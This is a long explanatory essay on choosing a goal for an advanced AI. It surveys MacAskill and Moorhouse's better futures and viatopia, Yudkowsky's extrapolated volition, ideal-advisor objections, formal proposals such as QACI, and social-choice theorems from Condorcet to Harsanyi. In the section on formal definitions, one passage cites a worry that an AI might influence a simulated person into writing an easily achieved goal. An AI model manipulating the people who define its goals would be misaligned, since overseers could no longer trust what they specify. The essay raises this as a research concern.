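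MacAskill and Moorhouse's test case is a "common-sense utopia", which resembles Archipelago at its best. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many cultures. Animals hardly suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse then look for serious flaws that the inhabitants might not notice. There may be far too few people, if a galaxy of good lives is much better than a planet of them. People may own conscious digital minds, or may give them votes and soon be outnumbered. People could also divide up space badly. If whoever arrives first can claim a galaxy, a few people may end up with nearly everything, but equal shares with little trade would leave vast resources with people who have no use for them.

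They suggest that one such flaw can ruin a future because a future's value may be the product of several factors instead of their sum. In a toy model, a future that scores 0.9 on each of five factors has a value of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If one score drops to 0.1, the average falls only to 0.74, but the product falls to about 0.07. The essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model's scores all lie between 0 and 1, so it can't represent a future that is worse than nothing.

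Their more general argument is about how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, even a superb civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

Value might instead have a ceiling, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think most such views are demanding too. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling, and good and bad things count separately and equally. One star's worth of bad things would then cancel half the value of a civilisation that was flawless around 10²² other stars. If bad things are subtracted from good ones before the ceiling applies, a future can have many flaws and still be mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this version implausible, partly because one extra solar system of happy people could then turn a future no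 better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. Many people would refuse to swap a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 60% chance of something even better and a 40% chance of extinction. On the essay's definition, these people value the common-sense utopia at more than 0.6. They would reply that people are bad at imagining very large numbers of good lives. That is true, but it doesn't show that value keeps growing with scale. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against thinking that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one must be barren.

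### Trade between ideals

Even if the best futures are rare, people with different ideals might get most of what they want by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a small group wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all other galaxies. Since the majority has little use for more than one galaxy, both groups would get nearly everything they want.

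Some groups could use the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value wisdom could agree to create beings with plenty of both. But trade helps much less when each group wants every galaxy for its own specific purpose. Two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, even though the two groups' beliefs look more alike.

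Trade could also help Clara. She might give Ben 200 of her planets in return for ending the bullfights, and he might prefer a bigger city to the bullfights. Being able to make such deals is an advantage over leaving each person in a sealed world. But once Ben knows that Clara will pay, he could threaten to hold more bullfights just to get more planets from her. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this danger seriously, because even a few threats that people carry out could destroy much of the future's value. They also aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

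MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. These arguments about trade and compromise helped raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that he expects trade to help without being enough.

### Viatopia

MacAskill later proposed aiming for a good intermediate stage, which he calls "viatopia". *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A summary of MacAskill's "Better Futures" describes viatopia as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. One version is the "long reflection", which he and the philosopher Toby Ord had promoted earlier. In it, humanity first makes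 itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a flourishing society would be like.

Viatopia resembles Yudkowsky's starting procedure in postponing the choice of a final destination. But viatopia is a society that people would live in while they made up their minds, whereas CEV was a program for working out what they would decide. Viatopia could include many different communities, as long as people could still change the rules between them. Handing out the galaxies as permanent private shares at this stage would be risky, because the owners might never agree to give them back. Somebody would therefore have to stop early settlers from claiming galaxies, and people who already knew what kind of world they wanted might have to wait a long time for it.

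## Working out what one person would want if better informed

Yudkowsky's starting procedure and Roko's Advocates both rely on extrapolation, which means working out what a person would want if she were better informed. An AI has to do this before it can build her utopia or weigh her wishes against anyone else's. Yudkowsky explained extrapolation using the example of a man called Fred.

### Fred and the boxes

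Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he asks for box A, and only because he guesses that the diamond is there. His volition is therefore box B, even though his decision is box A. Yudkowsky thought that handing him box A wouldn't really help him, because he would be disappointed when he opened it.

Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could tell him about the mistake, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him be disappointed so that he chooses more carefully next time. Fred presumably has wishes about how he is helped too, and may not like the diamond being moved without his knowledge.

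Yudkowsky then imagined asking Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, how to program a safe superintelligence. Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he can't yet ask. If his education went slightly differently, he would probably write a different program. But some of his present wishes still apply. He wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

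An AI would need a procedure that takes a model of Fred's mind, adds what the AI knows, and produces an account of his volition. A program given this job might not do it. Yudkowsky joked that a program could replace Fred with a potted plant and interpret the waving of its leaves. The clauses of Yudkowsky's definition are meant to specify which changes to the model leave it informative about Fred.

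### The clauses of the definition

Under "knew more", the AI corrects Fred's false belief but keeps his desire for the diamond, so the corrected Fred asks for box B. Yudkowsky later described the method in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post. The AI separates what a person values from what he believes, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs, and runs the decision again. A man who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, therefore gets water. Yudkowsky admitted that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, so values and beliefs may not separate cleanly.

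The "thought faster" clause gives the model more time or brainpower. Suppose Fred plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, he would still want the banana but would see and prefer a way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky also used this clause to cover thinking more intelligently, for example with extra neurons, which could change Fred far more than an extra week would.

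The clause "were more the people we wished we were" can change the goal itself. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI finds from its model of Fred that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. When the AI reduces the hatred in the model, the modelled Fred is horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concluded that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition.

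The condition "had grown up farther together" means that the AI models Fred as he would develop among other people, not as he would if he made all his decisions alone in a padded cell. A solitary Fred might never reconsider a grudge against the people of the next valley, but he might drop it if he had traded with them for twenty years. Other people can also make someone worse, and Yudkowsky thought the procedure might ignore some influences, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk television show.

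He added that our wishes should be extrapolated in the way we would want them to be. Before working out what Fred wants, the AI works out which of his desires he would want it to count. If Fred has an urge to gamble that he would rather not have, the AI might leave it out. The other clauses concern the procedure's ability to rewrite itself and agreement between people.

Yudkowsky said that, in principle, this extrapolation approximates what would happen if someone actually upgraded your mind. They would add the new knowledge, let you think for a year, and see what you believed after growing up for another fifty years. The AI would only have to predict the result, which is a matter of fact only once someone has decided what the upgrade consists of.

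### Spread, muddle and distance

Two of Yudkowsky's three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation are spread and muddle. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If the best available model gives Fred a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread. Muddle is how inconsistent the result is. If Fred would refuse a banana when offered one but complain if he didn't get one, his volition is muddled.

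Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. Box B is a short distance away, because Fred would agree as soon as someone told him where the diamond was. Sparing Steve is a medium distance away, because Fred might need years of education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, Fred couldn't understand his volition at all, so he wouldn't be outraged by it.

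The same change can affect these measures in different ways. Someone torn between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if she were a nicer person, so extrapolating her wish to be nicer reduces spread. But if she hasn't decided what sort of person she wants to be, that uncertainty may affect hundreds of her other decisions. Yudkowsky called the three measures ad hoc, expected to replace them, and gave no formula for calculating them.

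He did say that very distant wishes should count more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He didn't think this was a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably was a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Following a mistaken instruction can commit people to a life they don't want, whereas a mistaken warning usually removes only one of their many options.

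This reasoning assumes that holding back is fairly safe. If the incomprehensible future selves objected to a new vaccine, obeying them could lead to many deaths. Yudkowsky also soon moved this rule, along with others, out of the starting procedure.

Yudkowsky was much stricter about what people may do to one another. He thought that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running others' lives for their own good. But he saw little moral difference between shooting Fred and giving him a genie that warns him about a fatal wish and then grants it. So the case for letting an AI extrapolate further than a friend depends on the AI predicting better and having no urge to meddle. If spread and muddle became too great, he wanted a young AI to call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

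### Knowledge, arguments and self-knowledge

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an AI alignment reference site, reduces the changes to an individual mind to three, the first of which is better knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice but the refrigerator has only lemonade, you bring lemonade because you expect she would ask for it if she could see inside.

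A person's wants might also change if they considered more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Finally, a person's wants might change if they knew themselves better. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes might believe he does it out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would see how bitter he is towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind.

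These largely match the clauses about knowing more, thinking faster and being more the people we wished we were, but the list leaves out growing up together. The match is loosest for self-knowledge, because reading a printout only informs the man, while reducing Fred's hatred changes Fred. Arbital also includes some increase in self-control, and notes that this raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

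Better knowledge is the easiest change to defend, because opening the refrigerator shows who was right about what is in it. No similar check can show that a man who gave up revenge after a long talk has changed for the better, since a different speaker might have talked him into taking revenge.

Arbital also considers someone with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could let her choose from all three at once, give her whichever she would enjoy most, or leave the topping to her and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also predict what she would ask for once she understood that her preferences were circular. If the predicted answer varies wildly with how somebody explains the problem to her, Arbital recommends one of the simpler solutions. A simpler solution works for pizza because little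 is at stake and she can have a different topping tomorrow.

### Ideal advisers in ethics

Philosophers had long used imaginary, better-informed selves. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in the post Yudkowsky was commenting on, traced the idea to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the relevant facts. A desire for cigarettes that faded after enough vivid thought about lung disease would fail this test.

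What is good for a person can differ from what a fully informed version of her would want for herself. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed version would already know the time and have no wish to check. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed version would want the actual person to want. The informed version acts as an adviser, so philosophers call such accounts ideal-advisor theories.

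Michael Smith applied a similar idea to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994), arguing that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He thought people reach new desires mainly by checking whether their existing ones fit into a justifiable system, and he expected fully rational people to end up agreeing. Most of the disputes below are about whether even one person's better-informed desires would be consistent.

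Muehlhauser and Williamson pointed out that CEV has an easier task than ideal-advisor theories. An ideal-advisor theory defines what it is for something to be good for a person, so it has to give a plausible answer in every case. CEV uses the extrapolated person to find out what someone values, so a reasonably accurate answer may be enough. That helps with strange marginal cases, but helps less if there is no clear answer to approximate.

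### The objections of Sobel and Rosati

David Sobel raised four problems for ideal advisers in 1994, and Muehlhauser and Williamson applied them to CEV. The simplest is that people change, so a woman's informed self at twenty might advise her to travel, while her informed self at sixty might advise her to stay near her parents. Picking one seems arbitrary, but combining them requires a way to weigh them.

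The next two problems are about experience. Sobel argued that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can prevent her from experiencing another as she otherwise would. For example, someone who has been a celebrity for ten years can't find out what it is like to be a nun who has never thought about fame. An adviser might get round this by living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But remembering life as a nun alongside a thousand other lives is very different from being a nun, so the adviser may still misjudge that life, and the process might also drive her mad.

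Finally, an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that the actual person would be better off dead. We might feel the same about our own lives after a severe brain injury, even if those lives were still worth living.

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what a person can appreciate depends on their personality. To understand every possible life from the inside, a person would have to become many different people, and there may be no single point of view from which to compare all those lives. Even if a fully informed version of someone were possible, Rosati asked why that version's opinion should have any authority over the actual person.

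Muehlhauser and Williamson's answer was a parliament of possible selves. The AI models many versions of the woman, starting at different ages and developing in different ways, and some of them get seats, vote and make trades. No version has to forget anything, and the versions at twenty and sixty can reach a deal. However, no member has lived every life, and if most paths lead to madness, random selection would produce mostly mad members. Muehlhauser and Williamson also conceded that some members might still think the actual woman better off dead. One commenter asked why a parliament should settle disputes within a person when people don't accept one as the final answer to disputes between them.

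Yudkowsky questioned the assumption that living a life is the best way to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he didn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He wanted the AI to judge possible future experiences by his present values, including his concern for his future selves. This avoids the heroin problem, but it also makes it harder to discover that an unfamiliar life is good. For example, a man deaf from birth might see little value in music until he heard some.

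He thought the advice to die came from a quirk of human psychology. People judge their situation by gains and losses relative to what they are used to, and losses hurt more. An adviser who judged outcomes directly wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. Another commenter asked why the adviser would recommend death when it could recommend raising the person to its own level. An AI that could model the improved person might know how to do that.

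A commenter on *Against Utilitarianism*, a post about Sobel's argument, suggested that the advisers might eventually be unnecessary. If knowledge, intimacy, fun and independence explained why informed people change their desires, we could look at those causes directly. That would bring extrapolation closer to fun theory, although a short list of causes, like a short list of values, could leave things out.

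### The same arguments in two orders

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the most thorough version of the worry about conflicting selves in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He starts with a robot that has the goal of making paperclips written into it. Engineers can give the robot more knowledge and check that the goal is still there. But human beliefs, desires and habits are tangled together, so nobody can identify a person's values and check that an extrapolation has preserved them. The extrapolation procedure has to produce coherent values from all of these, and different procedures may produce different values.

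For example, a novel might contain no falsehoods but regularly turn its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he would call its effect brainwashing, and afterwards he would call it insight. Should the AI's model of him read it? One possible test is to distrust any influence that could have persuaded him of anything, as a drug might. This test would also reject the attachment people form to whatever town they grow up in, which few of us would call brainwashing. And it would not reject the novel, because the novel persuades through what it says.

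The order of arguments could matter as well. Suppose Hanna initially plans to split the $100,000 in her will equally between her family and strangers in need. An AI models her response to two arguments. One is that a child in danger matters just as much on the other side of the world, so strangers should get everything. The other is that love creates special duties, so her family should get everything. Assume that each argument moves her halfway from her current position to its conclusion.

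If Hanna hears the argument for strangers first, their share rises from $50,000 to $75,000, and the argument for family then cuts it to $37,500. In the opposite order, it falls to $25,000 and then rises to $62,500. In both cases she has heard the same arguments and made no factual mistakes. Hearing them again doesn't remove the difference, because if the two arguments keep alternating, the strangers' share ends up swinging between about $33,000 and $67,000, depending on which one she heard last.

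The halfway rule is invented, and a careful thinker might do better. The order in which someone learns evidence about facts needn't matter. If one test result triples the odds of a disease and another halves them, the final odds are 1.5 times the original odds whichever result comes first. Those multipliers come from how often each result occurs in people with and without the disease. There is no comparable record of how much an argument about love should count, and Hanna's own opinion may depend on what she has already heard.

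Carlsmith doubted that giving a person all the facts would pick out one answer about what she would want, because facts alone don't tell her how to resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake. A mind that really held all the facts might also be very unlike hers. He imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrors for reasons he can't explain to the original. The ordinary Carlsmith would prefer a field of happy puppies, and nothing independent of them both shows which is right. Yudkowsky called this kind of gap between a person and their extrapolated self a long distance, and he too was reluctant to take instructions from a self that far removed.

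Different procedures may still give many of the same answers. Carlsmith expected that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats, whatever else they disagreed about. Both Hannas leave at least $37,500 each to strangers and to her family. An AI could act on that much and let Hanna decide what to do with the remaining $25,000. Yudkowsky meant his procedure to work roughly this way, by modelling a range of possible outcomes and keeping options open where those outcomes diverge.

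### Asking which extrapolation we would want

Yudkowsky's more ambitious reply was to let the person help choose the method. He thought programmers only had to define extrapolation well enough for the AI to work out what better definition people would want. In Hanna's case, the AI could use a model of a slightly better-informed Hanna to predict how she would want it to handle arguments that give different results in different orders. She might want it to average over the orders, which would give $50,000 to each side.

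He saw that this could become circular, because people can't find out what "wiser" means by asking what they would mean by it if they were wiser. He therefore began with the present person, changed only by knowing more and thinking faster. She chooses a definition of wisdom, the AI extrapolates her in that direction, and the wiser version may then revise the definition. He compared the process to climbing a mountain. The extrapolation has to start in the foothills, with the current self, because nothing at the summit can lift it up.

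Carlsmith raises several difficulties for this approach. Hanna may be as torn about methods as she is about money. Treating her opinions about methods as final also seems to assume they are infallible, although she might reasonably reject a method because it would make her give up her family. Similarly, Fred's wish to stop hating is a desire about his desires, but it isn't obvious why such a desire should always override the others.

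Approval from the improved self is weak evidence too. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be glad of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky's starting point avoids the crudest form of this problem, because the present person has to approve the first step. But Arbital acknowledges that even "know more" seems complicated and value-laden. An AI that told Hanna about foreign poverty before telling her about her sister's debts might already have influenced her.

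Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested taking small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. The early steps would fix obvious problems, such as the risk of extinction, and people could then decide from a safer position how to continue. He thought this worked as a rule of thumb but not as a definition of what is good. Even an apparently simple step could shift the balance between someone's conflicting desires.

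Carlsmith preferred to treat the possible selves as advisers. A friend worried that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow that self. This is sensible advice for a person who can hear a prediction of what his idealised self would want and then decide what to do. An AI that acts directly on the prediction takes that decision away, unless its makers give somebody the power to refuse.

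### Whether the model would be a person

To predict what Fred would think after fifty more years, an AI might have to simulate him in great detail. If the simulated Fred were conscious, the AI would have created a person, possibly put him through decades of distress, and then switched him off. A parliament of selves would make this worse, because simulating 1,000 versions of each of eight billion people would create eight trillion such people.

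One commenter on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post quoted *The Hydrogen Sonata*, a Culture novel in which advanced civilisations face this problem. Most either avoid simulating people in such detail or keep the simulation running indefinitely, because turning it off would amount to genocide. Another commenter suggested giving the simulation's inhabitants an afterlife. Keeping them alive wouldn't undo anything they had already suffered.

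Yudkowsky answered in 2004 that people imagine one another all the time without creating anyone, and that an AI might likewise use approximate models. Large groups could also be easier to predict than individuals. An AI might be unable to predict Fred's answer but still be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on something. Group predictions are less helpful for a procedure that needs Fred's own answer.

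He was more worried that a ban on conscious simulations would bias the results, because it might prevent the AI from predicting what people would conclude about certain moral questions, including which simulations are conscious. "Ask me again about this problem in a year," he wrote. In his later comments he still had no good idea how an AI could value conscious experiences accurately without having any of its own. He compared this to modelling how things get wet without modelling any water.

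### Attempts at a formal definition

Some researchers have tried to define extrapolation mathematically. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) proposed what he believed was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

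Christiano defines the AI's utility function, U, as whatever one particular person would eventually produce if their brain were in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer and plenty of time. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is a definite number although nobody can calculate it. The AI wouldn't need to calculate U exactly, since it could act on its best estimate.

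Such a definition makes "knew more" and "thought faster" much less vague by fixing one person, one starting moment and one environment, but Carlsmith could still ask why those were the right ones. In a discussion of *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, one commenter also worried that the AI might influence the imagined person. If she tried to predict the AI while deciding what to write, it might choose its behaviour so that she would write a goal that was easy to achieve. The commenter considered this a strong argument against the whole approach.

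A later proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), builds the definition around a real event. Before the AI pursues any goal, it sends a user a large file of random data. She thinks about it for a day and replies. The AI's goal depends on what she would have replied if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a mathematical description of human values.

One day is too short for that, so the AI imagines a chain of days. In each one, the same woman starts from the same morning, reads the notes from the previous imagined day and adds to them. A thousand imagined days would give her nearly three years of thought, although only one day passes in reality. When she is satisfied, she writes an agreed phrase followed by her final answer. She resembles Sobel's adviser with amnesia, except that she never recovers her memories and has only her notes. Her character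 therefore has little time to drift, but she can't learn what it is like to live differently for longer than a day.

The random file helps to identify the right woman on the right day mathematically. A short message might also occur elsewhere in a very large universe, but a file of 1,000 random bits is one of about 10³⁰¹ possibilities. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson of Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, published a mathematical version that they believed filled in most of the critical details.

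The real exchange takes place before the AI begins pursuing its goal, so the AI has no ordinary way to manipulate her reply. But it may still have to simulate her in enough detail to create a conscious person. According to the proposal, an AI with good values would also care about people inside its own computations. However, the AI would have to run at least some of the simulations to find out what those values were.

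## What theory allows when many preferences are combined

Even if an AI could work out perfectly what each of eight billion people would want, many of their wishes would conflict, so it would still need a rule for combining them. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules since the eighteenth century, and some of the limits they proved apply however intelligent the AI is.

### Votes that go round in circles

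Suppose Dana, Emil and Femi are choosing a future for a planet they will share.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Farms | Cities | Forest |
| Emil | Cities | Forest | Farms |
| Femi | Forest | Farms | Cities |

Farms beat cities by two votes to one, because Dana and Femi prefer them. Cities beat forest by two to one, because Dana and Emil prefer them. Yet forest beats farms by two to one, because Emil and Femi prefer it. Whichever future the AI picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

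Voting in rounds doesn't help. If the first vote is between farms and cities, farms win and then lose to forest. If it is between cities and forest, farms win in the end. If it is between forest and farms, cities win in the end. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the planet's future. Hanna's will had a similar problem, but here nobody changes their mind between votes.

### Arrow's theorem

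The economist Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, asked whether any other rule could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one might have to meet:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
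- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. This is the "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions if there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second condition, as the example of the shared planet shows.

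Awarding points avoids cycles but fails the last condition. Suppose there are four options, and each voter gives four points to their favourite, then three, two and one. One voter puts farms first and cities second, and two others put cities first and farms second. Cities win by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves cities from second place to last, cities drop to 9 points and farms win, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

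That voter has a reason to lie about how much they dislike cities. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule that always picks a single winner, and under which at least three options can win, either has a dictator or sometimes rewards lying. An AI that infers people's wishes from models of their minds wouldn't depend on honest ballots, but people might still gain by changing what they really want before the AI models them.

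Arrow's theorem leaves open whether any actual group will get stuck in a cycle. Suppose futures lie along a line from the most comfortable to the most challenging, and each person likes a future less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a ranking in this case, and the middle voter's favourite wins. There is some evidence that discussion brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. That is mildly encouraging for Yudkowsky's idea of modelling how people would grow up together, though futures differ in far too many ways to fit on a single line.

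Amartya Sen found another conflict in 1970, between respecting unanimous wishes and letting people decide their own affairs. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* retells, Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he reads it, Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it, and nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which completes a cycle, so every outcome loses to another. The conflict comes from preferences about what somebody else does, such as the wish to end bullfights on another person's planet.

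### Adding strength of preference

Rankings leave out how much people care. If Femi would be miserable without a forest, a rule that took this into account could break the cycle in her favour. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it seems not to apply to such a rule.

However, measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately isn't enough. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous LessWrong post, made this objection to Yudkowsky's proposal, citing a 1977 proof by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler. Sen had proved a similar result in 1970.

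Utility numbers have no natural unit or zero point. They represent which gambles a person would accept, and multiplying all her numbers by ten or adding five to each leaves those gambles the same. Suppose Dana scores cities at 0.2 and farms at 0.3. We can rescale her numbers so that cities score 0 and farms score 1,000, and they still represent the same preferences. A rule that compares farms with cities and ignores every other option can therefore use only which of her two numbers is larger. Her ranking already contained that information, so Arrow's problem returns.

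The way around Arrow's theorem is to put everyone's welfare on a common scale as well. This requires interpersonal comparison, which means judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss. A rule that adds up everyone's welfare and chooses the highest total then meets all of Arrow's conditions. Even if we can tell only who is worse off than whom, a rule can meet them by choosing the future whose worst-off person does best, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls.

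Late in his life, Arrow also saw promise in letting voters grade options as "good" or "bad". A rule could then rank futures by their median grade. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone, since a "good" from a harsh judge may express more approval than a "very good" from a generous one.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) explain it with very little mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The theorem assumes that each person's evaluation of uncertain prospects follows expected utility, which multiplies each outcome's score by its probability and adds the results. It assumes the same of the overall evaluation, which here is the AI's. It also assumes that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall,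 and that it is better overall if it is also better for someone.

It follows that the overall value of a prospect is a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here W is the overall value, U₁ is the first person's utility, and w₁ is the positive weight that it receives.

In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's example, Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both score a coconut at 0. A coin toss decides what they get in one of two gambles. In the first, heads gives both the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both gambles, each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they like, so the two are equally good for Ann and for Bob. By the last assumption, they are equally good overall.

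Two coconuts have an overall value of 0, so half the value of pleasing both people must equal half the value of pleasing only Ann plus half the value of pleasing only Bob. The value of pleasing both is therefore the sum of the other two values. When Bob always has a coconut, the overall value depends only on Ann, so it is her utility multiplied by some weight. The same is true of Bob when Ann always has a coconut.

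Someone who cares about equality may reject the claim that the two gambles are equally good, because the first always treats Ann and Bob alike, whereas the second always leaves one of them with a coconut. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay, argues that the assumptions are more trustworthy than the intuition that an AI's goal needs an extra term for equality. This dismisses the objection too quickly, because someone who prefers the first gamble has a reason to reject one of the assumptions.

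The theorem leaves room for helping the worse-off, because utility need not rise in proportion to well-being. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while a pair with 10 and 0 has about 3.2, so the equal outcome is better. But the same square root makes it better for each person to avoid risky gambles with their own well-being. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, someone who wants strong concern for the worse-off must therefore also accept strong caution about risk, and vice versa.

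### Why the weights stay open

Suppose Ana and Ben must share a future of comfort, a future of challenge or a mixture of the two. Ana scores comfort at 1 and challenge at 0, Ben does the reverse, and both score the mixture at 0.6.

| | Comfort | Challenge | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Ben, with his numbers tripled | 0 | 3 | 1.8 |
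| New total | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |

The mixture wins at first, with 1.2. If we triple Ben's numbers, challenge wins by 3 to 2.4, but Ben's preferences haven't changed. On either scale, he would swap the mixture for a gamble between challenge and comfort if the chance of challenge were above 60%, so no choice he makes for himself could show which scale is right.

Harsanyi's formula allows any positive weights. The mixture scores highest if Ben's weight is between two-thirds and one and a half times Ana's. Comfort scores highest below that range, and challenge above it. An AI that chooses the mixture therefore treats their stakes as roughly equal, whether or not anyone told it to. Harsanyi thought that people who accept his assumptions must likewise act as if they could compare one person's utility with another's.

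Whether such comparisons have a factual basis depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasure, nobody can feel both Ana's and Ben's to compare them. If it is the satisfaction of preferences, we could count everybody's best outcome as equally good, but then someone who is happy with cheap food counts the same as someone who is satisfied only by caviar. If it consists of things like health and resources, comparison is easier, but people may not agree on which things to include.

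Harsanyi also suggested imagining that you have an equal chance of becoming Ana or Ben, with that person's tastes. You would then have to decide how bad it is to be Ben in a comfortable world compared with being Ana in a challenging one. This makes the choice more impartial, but two thoughtful people might still answer differently.

### Putting everyone on the same scale

Since nobody can observe the right weights, some researchers have looked for a fair way to set them. The simplest is the zero–one rule, which scores each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. Ana's and Ben's preferences are already scored this way, so the mixture wins.

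However, the result can depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a future of constant war. Ana scores it at −9 on her old scale, and Ben finds it as bad as comfort. Ana's scores now run from −9 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives comfort 1, the mixture 0.96 and challenge 0.9. Ben's scores stay the same. Challenge now beats the mixture by 1.9 to 1.56, because Ana's very low score for war shrinks the differences between her other scores.

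*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* tentatively recommends giving everyone's utilities the same variance instead. Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The paper argues that this method gives everyone an "equal say". The paper is mainly about moral uncertainty, where a person who partly believes several ethical theories has to compare their verdicts, but the mathematical problem is the same.

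Any such rule must also specify which options it covers. If it rescales people's utilities using only the currently available options, it can choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. The paper therefore favors averaging over all the choices someone might face, weighted by how likely each is.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who worked on rescaling methods with MacAskill, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, describes two of their limits. If a rescaling method has no dictator and never chooses an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody, it can be neither independent of irrelevant alternatives nor immune to lying.

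### How a rule can favour the wrong people

In January 2025 Thomas Cederborg, who had criticised Roko's plan for separate utopias, described two ways that an aggregation rule can fail badly. One concerns rules that always choose the majority winner. If 51% of people agree on a future that includes tormenting the other 49%, that future wins every vote. Under a united majority, majority voting produces a consistent ranking with no cycles, but it gives the minority no protection.

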